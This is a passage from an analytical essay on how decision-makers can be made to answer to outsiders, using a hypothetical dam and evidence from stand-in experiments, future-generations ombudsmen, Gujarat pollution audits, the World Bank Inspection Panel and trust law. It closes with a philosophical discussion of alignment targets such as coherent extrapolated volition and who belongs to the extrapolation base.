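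| | No stand-in: chose B | With stand-in: chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | 12 of 42 groups | 13 of 42 groups |
| Villages | 31 of 42 groups | 36 of 42 groups |

In Dhaka the stand-in made almost no difference. In the villages, most groups chose B even without a stand-in, and adding one raised the number only slightly. Across both areas, the researchers estimated that a stand-in raised the probability of choosing B by 8.4 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Kuo and colleagues describe the rural effect as significant, but the counts in this working paper don't support that. Comparing 36 out of 42 groups with 31 out of 42 gives a p-value of about 0.17, even ignoring the links between groups in the same session. The published version, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), also concludes that the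 stand-in was ineffective for urban people.

This failure is hard to reconcile with one of the Japanese findings. After the students had decided, Kamijo and colleagues asked them how they would divide points with a stranger, and classed those who preferred generous and equal divisions as "prosocial". The stand-in made little difference in groups where all three members were prosocial. Among groups with at least one member who wasn't, 13 of the 21 with a stand-in chose B, compared with none of the 9 without one. So stand-ins seemed to help most where people were less generous. But in Dhaka 53 of the 84 groups had no prosocial members, and the stand-in didn't help them.

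The instructions may explain part of the difference. The Japanese stand-in had to negotiate for later groups, not herself. Shahrier and colleagues asked their stand-in to think about her own group as well as later ones, and gave the group five minutes instead of ten. A representative who must also look after her own group has a weak mandate to speak for later ones, and a short meeting gives her little time to do so. Shahrier and colleagues attribute the difference to competitive city life. Their study didn't vary the instructions, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

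A stand-in may also have a harder time representing people whom the decision-makers regard as foreign. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies using the same kind of game, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People were more likely to choose the sustainable option when they believed it would benefit future members of their own group, and chose more selfishly when the benefits would go to another group. This was true both of groups the researchers invented and of Japanese and Chinese nationality. The later groups in Kochi were fellow students, which may have made them easier to represent. A stand-in for the town's grandchildren would have a similar advantage, but a stand-in for the valley would have to argue for people whom the council already tends to discount.

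The laboratory evidence supports trying stand-ins but not relying on them. A stand-in can raise a neglected interest and sometimes win the argument, but the largest effect comes from a small experiment, and the larger field study did not reproduce it.

### Three offices for future generations

Several governments have appointed stand-ins for people not yet born. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and its Speaker appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it for a five-year term. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills that might affect future generations, though not on defence or foreign affairs. He had no veto, but he could ask for reasonable time to prepare his opinion, so a government in a hurry to pass a bill might negotiate with him rather than wait.

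Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor, which had the same effect as dismissing him. It abolished the post in 2010.

Hungary gave its commissioner more power and, on paper, better protection. Parliament created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp in 2008, by the required two-thirds majority. He could investigate complaints from the public, comment on draft laws and press for a halt to projects that threatened serious environmental damage. In one case, he investigated and opposed a planned straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards.

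The two-thirds rule protected the office only while no party had two thirds of the seats. The alliance that won the 2010 election had that majority and wrote a new constitution. From 2012 a single commissioner for fundamental rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, and the advocate for future generations became one of this commissioner's deputies, with much less power to act alone. Fülöp resigned that year. The government reorganised the whole ombudsman system at the same time, so the change can't be read simply as punishment for his work. But the office was no safer even though the only people it had annoyed were following the rules.

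The Welsh office has the weakest formal powers of the three. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, Welsh ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years and fund the office. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they take account of the long term, and make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or decides on another way of meeting its duties. The body therefore judges whether its own reason for refusing is good enough, which is the problem the commissioner was meant to solve.

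The office still seems to have had some influence. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a new stretch of motorway around Newport that the Welsh Government had spent years planning. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental impact. Howe's objections may have influenced him, but the cost alone was a strong reason to stop, and environmental groups had opposed the road long before her office existed. Derek Walker succeeded Howe in March 2023 for a seven-year term, so the Welsh office, unlike Israel's, outlasted its first holder.

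Three cases are too few to show that powerful representatives get abolished and harmless ones survive. Wales may have kept its commissioner because the Act was popular, and the Knesset may really have wanted to save money. Still, the two offices that could slow a government down lost their independence within a few years, while the one that survived longer could only advise. What any of them achieved is also hard to measure, because nobody can know which laws would have passed or which roads would have been built without them.

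### Depending on the people one is meant to correct

If the council appoints and pays the valley's representative and can abolish her post, she depends on the party she is there to correct. That dependence could affect what she does even if the council never threatens her.

Suppose a valley commissioner is worth 30 to the town, in the units of the earlier model, because she improves its reputation and heads off some lawsuits. The council will tolerate her as long as the town loses less than that from her objections, so she can get it to move a footpath or leave a wood standing. But if the dam is worth 100 to the town and she has the power to stop it, the council does better to abolish her post and build. If she foresees this, she may decide to criticise the dam only mildly, so that she keeps her post and can still win smaller concessions. She might be right, since if she tried to stop the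 dam, the valley would lose its commissioner and the dam would be built anyway. But the valley would then have no effective representation in the decision to flood it.

The council also influences the outcome by choosing her, even if it does not try to pick someone it can control. Councillors who think the valley exaggerates its losses will prefer a candidate who seems balanced to them, and that is likely to be someone who also thinks the losses are exaggerated.

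The Kochi experiment doesn't include this mechanism. The stand-ins there depended on their groups for money, yet many argued against their own interests, so dependence doesn't make a stand-in useless. But each stand-in took part in only one decision, and the other two members of her group couldn't remove her or choose a more agreeable replacement for next time, whereas a commissioner who serves for years has to think about her budget and her successor.

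A longer term, a protected budget and appointment by someone other than the council would all make her more independent. These protections work only as long as the council can't change the rules, and Hungary's two-thirds requirement shows how quickly it can gain the power to do so. Outsiders lose most when an office meant for them is abolished, and by definition they can't vote against those who abolished it. The farmers could protect her better by choosing and paying her themselves. She would then answer to them and no longer be a stand-in, though the council could still refuse to let her into its meetings.

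## Can outside reviewers tell whether outsiders were adequately answered?

The town could also keep the power to decide but have someone else judge whether it has answered the farmers adequately. A *reviewer* is a court, panel, auditor or other body that checks a decision it did not make. If the reviewer finds the town's answer inadequate, the town can't build the dam.

Outside review would answer the objection, because the town would no longer apply the standard to itself. But a reviewer helps the farmers only if it can tell a good answer from a bad one and has no reason of its own to accept a bad one.

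### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer could ask four different questions about the town's answer:

- Did the town follow the required process? For example, did it notify the farmers and hold a hearing before the vote?
- Did it give reasons? Its published decision should deal with each objection the farmers raised, including the pipeline.
- Are the facts true? The town may have claimed that the lake is 90 miles away, or that only 40 houses stand in the valley.
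- Are the reasons good enough to justify what the farmers will lose?

A clerk could answer the question about process from the minutes, and could check whether each of the farmers' objections got a reply. The facts take more work, but a surveyor can measure the distance to the lake and count the houses. Neither can settle whether the reasons are good enough. Suppose two reviewers accept everything the clerk and the surveyor found, yet one thinks that cheaper water can justify flooding people's homes and the other doesn't. More measurement won't resolve their disagreement, because it depends on a moral judgment about how much a home matters compared with a water bill.

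An audit checks a claim against independent evidence, such as a bank statement or a second water sample. There is no independent record of whether a farmer's objection was reasonable. Scanlon thinks there are facts about what is reasonable, but even if he is right, a reviewer can find them only by reasoning about the case, as the council did. A review of the town's reasons is therefore a second judgment on the same question, though it may well be a better one because the reviewer, unlike the town, won't receive the water.

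Lawmakers can make part of the moral judgment in advance. If the county requires a town that floods a house to provide another of equal size nearby, an inspector with a tape measure can enforce the rule. The inspector checks facts instead of judging the town's reasons, which is much easier. But the inspector can't tell whether a house of equal size is enough for someone who has lost a farm.

Courts often avoid the moral question or ask a weaker version of it. English judges have traditionally struck down an official decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. Two common defences of this restraint are that officials know more than judges about matters like water supply and that officials answer to voters. The first defence applies to the dam, but accountability to voters doesn't protect the farmers, who aren't among the council's voters.

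### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about reviewers comes from a case where they had to answer a purely factual question. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment on environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, samples the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports the readings to the state pollution regulator.

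The system's rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the fees plants paid, some auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

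All 473 eligible plants in two regions entered the experiment, and the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a different system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineers who repeated a random 20% of readings |
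| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The engineers made their repeat visits, called back-checks, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the experiment they also back-checked a sample of plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

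The auditors the plants hired were very unreliable. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit, while 59 percent of the back-check readings were over it. They reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

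The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. Some dishonesty remained, and auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and many remained over the limit.

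Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator responded to the reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

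People living downstream of these plants are outsiders who had no vote in the plants' decisions and did not choose the auditors, yet they probably got cleaner water. This is strong evidence that an outside check can protect people without giving them any part in the decision. It also partly answers Vermeule's concern that outside review may cost more than it is worth. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

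The experiment is less informative about a sincere council, because the auditors seem to have known the truth, or known that they hadn't looked for it, and the reform mostly rewarded honesty. Even accurate readings could not have shown the auditors whether the legal limit was too lax for people who fish in the river.

The experiment also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They think the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, back-checks won't stop an audit firm from profiting from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

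The plants didn't volunteer for this. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. The regulator had power over the plants and wanted accurate reports. The town will face a similar check only if some authority above it, such as the state government, wants one too.

### A reviewer chosen for leniency

The earlier model of bias can include a reviewer. The council discounts the farmers' losses by b = 0.3, so it approves a project that gains the town 100 as long as the farmers lose no more than about 143. Suppose the reviewer applies its own discount. A project must then pass both the council and the reviewer, so the lower of their two limits on losses applies.

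| Reviewer's discount | Reviewer blocks losses above about | Projects it stops that the council would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Losses from 100 to 143 |
| 0.1 | 111 | Losses from 111 to 143 |
| 0.3 | 143 | None |
| 0.4 | 167 | None |

A reviewer with b = 0.1 isn't perfectly fair but still stops the dam that would cause the farmers a loss of 130. A reviewer with b = 0.4 allows losses up to 167, and the council never proposes a project that harmful. This second reviewer could read every file carefully for thirty years without stopping a project, and the town could then cite its record of passing every review.

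The town can end up in this position without seeking a lenient reviewer, because councillors tend to choose a reviewer, like a stand-in, who seems balanced to them. A reviewer with b = 0.1 sees the loss of 130 as 117, which looks exaggerated to councillors who see it as 91. A reviewer with b = 0.3 also sees 91, and will never block anything they want to build.

Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would help. If half the available reviewers have b = 0.1 and half have b = 0.4, a random draw picks a useful reviewer half the time, while the council might never choose one. A reviewer who can't win more work by being lenient also has less reason to become lenient.

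Deference can have the same effect as bias. Suppose an unbiased reviewer, like an English judge, overrules the council only when it is clearly wrong. If "clearly wrong" means that losses exceed gains by more than half, this reviewer blocks only losses above 150, so it never stops the council either. Some deference may still be wise if the reviewer knows little about water, but the margin has to be smaller than the council's typical error.

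False information can mislead even a fair and strict reviewer. If the town's consultants report the farmers' loss of 130 as 95, a reviewer with b = 0 compares 95 with the gain of 100 and approves the dam. So the facts are worth checking even where no one can audit the moral judgment.

Back-checks work less well on moral judgments, because a second panel can only add another opinion. Two panels of town residents may agree and still undervalue farms. One could at least test reviewers for favouritism by giving them pairs of invented disputes with identical figures, where the town floods the valley in the first and the valley floods the town in the second. A reviewer who permits the first and forbids the second breaks Forst's requirement of reciprocity. The test wouldn't catch a reviewer who thinks farms are worth little whoever owns them.

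### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends money to governments for projects such as roads and dams. Its member governments vote on its decisions, but people who lose land to a project have no vote. Since 1994 they have been able to complain to a three-member Inspection Panel. In IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter describe the panel as the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation.

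Two or more people in the borrowing country who share a concern may file a complaint, or have a local representative file it. They must believe that a project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank failed to follow its own policies. These rules give them *standing*, the recognised right to bring a complaint before a reviewer, even though they have no vote at the Bank and may have opposed the government that took out the loan.

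The Panel compares what the Bank did with the Bank's own policies on matters such as public consultation, environmental assessment and involuntary resettlement. It therefore deals mainly with process and facts, and doesn't judge whether a dam is worth what it does to the people living behind it. Some of the policies contain moral judgments. For instance, the Bank requires projects that displace people to restore their livelihoods to at least the previous level, and the Panel can investigate whether that happened. But the Bank made these judgments itself, and it can rewrite the policies. If the town could write its own standard this way, it might promise the farmers one public meeting, hold it and pass its review.

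The Panel doesn't make the final decisions either. It recommends whether to investigate, and the Bank's Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member governments, decides. If the Panel then finds that the Bank broke its rules, the Bank's management proposes an action plan and the Board approves it. According to the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025), management has reported to the Board twice a year since 2016 on how it is carrying out these plans, and the Panel publishes the reports.

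An independent panel judges whether the Bank broke its rules, but the Bank decides what to do about it. The Bank's Board is separate from management and has reasons to discipline management, which makes this arrangement better than letting management judge alone. But the Board also approves the Bank's loans, so when it considers a remedy, it is partly judging the results of its own decision.

Bradlow and Hunter counted 186 complaints by May 2026, or about six a year. The complaints were about projects in 56 countries, and 52 of them came from Africa. The yearly rate hasn't changed much recently. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports eight new requests in the financial year 2025, of which the Panel registered six.

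The number of complaints doesn't show how often people obtained a remedy, and Bradlow and Hunter give no figure for that. Counting action plans wouldn't show it either, because a plan is only a promise to put things right, and some complaints may lead the Bank to fix a problem before anyone investigates. To estimate a complainant's chances of a remedy, researchers would have to follow complainants for years and find out whether they got new land, clean water or money.

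Bradlow and Hunter say the Bank's complaint bodies have a mixed record. They count a case about risks to women and children from road building in Uganda as a success. As a failure, they cite a case handled by a sister body that takes complaints about private-sector projects. It found that the International Finance Corporation, which funds such projects for the World Bank Group, had broken its rules over a coal-fired power plant in India, and nothing happened. Both professors helped establish the Inspection Panel, so they are unlikely to judge it too harshly.

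The Bank can also restructure the bodies that review it. In September 2025 the Board appointed a two-person task force to study whether to merge the Inspection Panel with the other complaint bodies, and it was considering the final report in May 2026. The task force thought a merger was feasible but warned that a badly managed one could make the reviewers less independent. Bradlow and Hunter want to keep a three-member panel, with staggered six-year terms, to judge whether the Bank followed its rules, because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. Their proposal seems sensible, but as in Hungary, such protections last only as long as the institution under review chooses to keep them.

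### Trust law's rule against self-dealing

Trust law has a way to control conflicts of interest without asking a reviewer to judge anyone's reasons. A trustee manages property for someone else, such as an orphaned child, and traditionally must act solely in that beneficiary's interest. If a trustee buys the child's field for himself, the child can have a court undo the sale, even if the trustee can prove that the price was fair. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because the court stops inquiring once it finds that the trustee was on both sides of the deal.

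Suppose the trustee paid $110,000 for the field when the best outside offer was $100,000. The child can still undo the sale. She probably will if the field is worth $150,000 a few years later, and she won't bother if it is worth $80,000. The trustee bears any fall in price but may lose any gain, so the purchase is unattractive however honest he is. He can avoid this problem if the person who set up the trust authorised the sale, the beneficiaries gave informed consent, or a court approved it beforehand.

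Under the rule, courts ask who was on each side of the deal, which is easier to judge than whether the deal was good enough. As a result, they sometimes punish trustees who have done nothing wrong. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, objects that judges apply the rule even where the trust lost nothing or gained. In one of his cases, *In re Will of Gleeson*, the owner of an Illinois farm died about two weeks before the lease ran out, and her tenant was also the trustee she had named. With so little time to find another farmer, he stayed on for a year at a higher rent. The court made him give up his profit, although nobody showed that he had acted dishonestly or that the trust had lost money.

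Langbein would let a deal stand despite the trustee's conflict of interest if the trustee could prove it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. He argues that conflicts are common in ordinary life and that corporate law already allows many of them. He also thinks the strict rule against such deals reflects an old fear that trustees could hide what they had done. Courts were once poor at finding facts but are now much better at it, and trustees must now keep records and disclose information.

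The law professor Melanie Leslie defended the strict rule in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, a response to Langbein (William & Mary Law Review, 2005). Her companion article, *Trusting Trustees* (2005), considers why market pressure may not make trustees behave well. A family can't easily compare trustees or switch to another, and the beneficiaries may be children. The trustee also knows more about the deal than the beneficiaries do. If he is allowed to argue that it was fair, they have to pay lawyers and valuers to prove him wrong, and some will give up. Under the strict rule, they need to prove only that he was the buyer.

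Langbein's proposal keeps the burden of proof on the trustee, which partly addresses this worry. The rest of the disagreement depends on how good courts are at recognising an unfair deal. The strict rule stops good deals along with bad ones, while Langbein's would let through the bad ones that a court can't detect. The strict rule seems better for the child's field, because someone else can buy it if the trustee can't, so the child loses little. Langbein has the stronger case in *Gleeson*, where there was hardly any time to find another tenant.

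The law has already moved some way towards his position. Courts have sometimes spared amateur trustees by finding that the person who set up the trust had implicitly allowed the conflict. A commentary on JD Supra notes, with evident disapproval, that under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, people who manage another person's affairs under a power of attorney aren't liable merely because they also benefited, as long as they act carefully and in that person's best interest.

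The strict rule doesn't suit the farmers' case, because a trustee is supposed to serve only the beneficiaries, while the council is supposed to serve the town. Every dam that helps the town and floods the valley involves a conflict of interest, so letting the farmers undo any such decision would allow them to veto even a fully justified dam. Langbein's version fits better because the dam could stand if the town proved to a reviewer that it was justified, with any doubt counting against the town. But the reviewer would then have to judge the town's reasons, which the strict rule was designed to avoid.

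The strict rule would be more useful for the choice of reviewer. The town can't avoid having an interest in water, but it can easily avoid picking or paying its reviewer. If it does either, the approval could lapse automatically, whether or not the reviewer was fair. In Gujarat, such a rule would have invalidated every audit under the usual system. That would have been harsh on any honest auditors, but the regulator could rarely tell who they were.

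### When outsiders cannot impose a penalty

If the reviewer finds against the town, someone has to make the town comply. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, studies bodies that make rules or run programmes across borders, including the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. He argues that they systematically pay too little attention to vulnerable people and poorly organised groups, a problem he calls disregard. He attributes it mainly to how these bodies are structured. They have narrow missions and depend on powerful governments and well-organised businesses for members and money. An honest, conscientious official can therefore overlook a village because nothing in her job brings it to her attention.

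Stewart says people use "accountability" too loosely. In his stricter sense, it requires an identifiable person who can demand an account from the decision-maker, evaluate it, and impose a sanction or obtain some other remedy. Keohane (2006) comments on an earlier version of this argument in *Memo for Workshop Accountability in World Politics*. He agrees that these entitlements distinguish such arrangements from pressure through markets or reputation.

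Only five arrangements meet Stewart's test. Voters can remove representatives, superiors can discipline subordinates, supervisory bodies can correct those they oversee, funders can withdraw money, and people with legal rights can enforce them. The first four belong to whoever gave the decision-maker its authority or money, which here means the town's voters and taxpayers, not the farmers. Grant and Keohane (2005) draw a related distinction in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* between a "delegation" model, where power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, and a "participation" model, where they answer to those they affect. The council is already accountable under the delegation model, which adds to the farmers' problem because its voters want the dam.

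This leaves the farmers with their legal rights, if they have any. Stewart classes a duty to give reasons separately from accountability, as a measure that may make decision-makers more attentive. By his definition, Owen's duty of justification makes the town accountable to the farmers only if they can take a bad answer to someone with the power to correct it. The Inspection Panel meets part of this definition because complainants can trigger an investigation, but neither they nor the Panel can order the Bank to pay them.

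Stewart is doubtful about giving disregarded groups a share in decisions. Powerful members don't want to share authority, adding more decision-makers may stop an organisation from doing its job, and poorly organised people are hard to represent. He has more hope for open procedures, such as a chance to comment on a proposal and have someone review the result. But he insists these must be available to everyone, and better-funded groups can spend more on using them. If the council chose the pipeline to spare the valley, a company that expected to build the dam could use the same review to delay the pipeline.

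Some outsiders have no enforceable rights and no reviewer to go to. *Accountability in an Unequal World* (Rubenstein, 2007) starts from the usual view that holding someone accountable involves punishing them if they fail in their obligations without an excuse. Weak people can't do this to powerful ones. Rubenstein doesn't expect inequality to disappear soon, so in the meantime she proposes a second-best form, surrogate accountability, in which a third party imposes the sanction on behalf of those who can't.

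For the farmers, the surrogate might be a state government that withholds the town's road grant, or a supermarket chain that stops buying from the town's food factory. Unlike a stand-in, who argues for the farmers inside the council, a surrogate acts from outside and can penalize the town for a bad decision. In the model, the dam is worth 100 to the town. If the councillors expect to lose a grant worth 20 by building it, their net gain falls to 80, and they will accept losses to the farmers only up to about 114, since 0.7 × 114 is about 80. They then refuse the dam that would cause the farmers a loss of 130. So a threat can offset some of the council's bias even if the councillors remain as biased as before.

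The threat works only if the council believes it before the valley is flooded, because withholding the grant afterward won't bring the farms back. The surrogate also has to judge whether the town answered the farmers properly, and its own interests may affect that judgment. A state government that needs the town's votes at the next election may decide the town's explanation was good enough, and the farmers, who can't punish the town themselves, may not be able to punish the state either.

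## What changes when an AI works out what outsiders would accept?

Suppose the council hands the dam decision to an AI and tells it to choose whatever everyone affected could accept. The AI doesn't drink the town's water, pay its bills or run for election there, and it can quickly read every survey of the valley. If people are biased because they live on one side of a dispute, an AI might be able to judge fairly when no one from the town or the valley could.

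An AI's *alignment target* is the set of values, wishes or principles that its developers build it to serve. Two proposed targets would make an AI answer to people whom nobody consults. One has the AI work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and the other has it work out what they would agree to in a fair negotiation. Both rely on hypothetical justification, so Forst and Abizadeh would object even if the AI never made a mistake. A more practical question is whether using an AI really takes the judgment away from the people who want the dam.

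### Coherent extrapolated volition

The older proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky designed for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In his first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew the facts.

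The superintelligence would model what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act only where those wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making something happen. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, since people's extrapolated wishes might favour replacing the system with another.

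Yudkowsky designed the proposal partly to keep programmers from favouring themselves. One of his tests is to remove names from the advice given to them. Dennis may think it fair that he should own the world, but he can't recommend this if his advice can't mention Dennis. Yudkowsky also asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right. They wouldn't accept his values, so he could only urge them to distrust their present opinions and to include the whole world. He concludes that he should follow the same advice.

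The council could use this test by asking how it would want the valley to decide if the valley were upstream. This is a good way to choose a procedure and resembles Forst's requirement of reciprocity. But the council could choose a perfectly even-handed procedure and still underestimate what a farm is worth when applying it.

### Who belongs to the extrapolation base?

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose idealised wishes the AI is meant to work out and follow. Yudkowsky would begin with all humans alive at the time. He would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

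Those outside the base therefore depend on the goodwill of those inside it, as Irish Catholics depended on Protestants in Burke's day. Yudkowsky recognized this danger. Suppose only 20 percent of people turn out to care about fairness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The rest might support a rule that anyone with a computer may do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The rule harms nobody who has a vote, so it passes. By Dulany's test, the victims have no protection, because the people deciding would not suffer from a bad decision. Even people inside the base might lose their place, since Yudkowsky admits that the 80 percent could vote to exclude the other 20.

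He nonetheless refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design. He thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would result in such a bill anyway.

A later explanation, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more hopeful about animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so strong objections from a small minority should be enough to prevent it. This is plausible for cruelty that hardly anyone wants, but less reassuring when the harm greatly benefits the people in the base, as flooding the valley benefits the town.

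The copy of this article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives two reasons not to include all mammals in the base from the start. People who want to include them might be wrong that it's a good idea. They might also care about animals' welfare but dislike the animals' extrapolated wishes. The article concedes that the same two reasons would let the project's contributors extrapolate only their own wishes instead of all of humanity's.

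The article therefore relies on a third reason for leaving mammals out. They don't fund the project, decide whether it goes ahead, or get angry with people who seem to be seizing the world. "The people who are still alive" is an obvious line that rival groups could all agree on, and it includes everyone in the current political process. The article treats the dead similarly. The living can vote to add the physicist Leo Szilard if they think it fair, but he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the programmers leave him out.

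This may be a sensible way to stop people fighting over an AI, but it is a very poor justification to those left out, because they are excluded partly for being unable to object. A town could use the same reasoning to exclude people in a valley who are too weak to cause trouble. The criterion is also applied inconsistently, since the proposed base includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't object either.

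The philosopher Adrià Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would directly include sentient non-humans among those whose wishes the AI extrapolates. A superintelligence could affect both animals and possible future digital minds in ways that matter morally, so he thinks their interests shouldn't count only to the extent that humans care about them. One worry is that ants or dust mites would outnumber everyone else and take control. Moret replies that the AI would follow what ants would want after extrapolation, which could be very different from what they want now.

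That answers the worry about numbers only by making the result depend on how someone extrapolates an ant. An ant that understood moral arguments would hardly be an ant any more. Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty with babies. A six-month-old doesn't have the goal of growing into an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in her mind might turn her into something her parents wouldn't recognise. The method's designer must decide what counts as improving such a mind, and that decision may largely determine what the mind is found to want.

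Moret's proposal is still an improvement for animals, because a human majority that didn't care about them could no longer ignore them. But animals would depend on human designers to interpret them, much as they depend on trustees in Scanlon's theory.

### The last judge

Since the extrapolation might go badly wrong, somebody should probably check the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would examine the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would let programmers shut the process down but not steer it. The Alignment Forum article imagines the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

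Such extreme secrecy is needed because people who see the result may be tempted to change it. The article imagines ancient Greeks building the system, looking at the future it predicts, and being horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they could adjust the design until the deaths came back, they would be imposing their own values. Yudkowsky allows for perhaps three attempts at a design, and says that looking through many designs for one that suits you is like gerrymandering.

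A judge who can only say no has much less power than one who can rewrite the plan. But a veto preserves the status quo, in which some people are much better off than others, and nobody outside the base gets one. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, where slavery was gone and people of different races could marry. A last judge chosen from the slaveholders of 1800 could have sincerely answered no and kept slavery going. A judge who eats meat may likewise be shocked by a future that bans keeping animals for food.

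The Alignment Forum article adds a check for the people who build the AI, who might worry that 90 percent of humanity is selfish at heart. The AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. If the builders' own extrapolated wishes would reject the result, the AI removes the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to act without caring about others, and tries again. If that fails too, the project stops. The article defends this check by arguing that "our own power may not be used against us".

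That is a good reason for the contributors to refuse to build something terrible. But it also puts them in the same position as the council, deciding whether the outcome is good enough for everyone else. The test uses their idealised wishes rather than their present ones, which may make them fairer judges than the council. It offers no protection if the method of idealising them is faulty.

Yudkowsky's AI might not explain itself to anyone either. He thinks that between humans, Fred's disagreement is final once Fred has heard the argument, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He doesn't hold the AI to this rule. If someone disagrees with it, he thinks the AI might appropriately stay silent, because people should develop their own philosophies instead of taking orders from an imaginary god. A farmer who protested might therefore get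 no answer, which is less than Owen's duty requires of the town.

### Justifying an AI to the people it affects

The second kind of target starts from that duty. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two common answers to what AI should be aligned with: human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, or enough weight to the need to justify an AI's operation to those it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

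Whether such a process could justify anything to people who disagree about morality is the subject of Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If developers could prove that they had programmed the correct moral principles, that would be justification enough. They can't, because reasonable people disagree about the principles and about whether correct ones exist. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill by giving the people affected a say. To show that this prevents illegitimate coercion, and that letting experts choose the principles doesn't, they would have to establish four claims:

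1. Developers can coerce people through the principles they give an AI.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent it in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum think all four are open to dispute. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its developer isn't coercing a customer who can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher. So experts could perhaps prevent coercion without a vote, by making sure people always have several differently aligned AIs to choose from.

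This solution works for users, but the farmers aren't users of the town's AI. If it recommends the dam, being able to buy a different assistant doesn't help them. Competition between developers might even hurt them, since a council that can choose between several AIs can choose the one most generous to the town.

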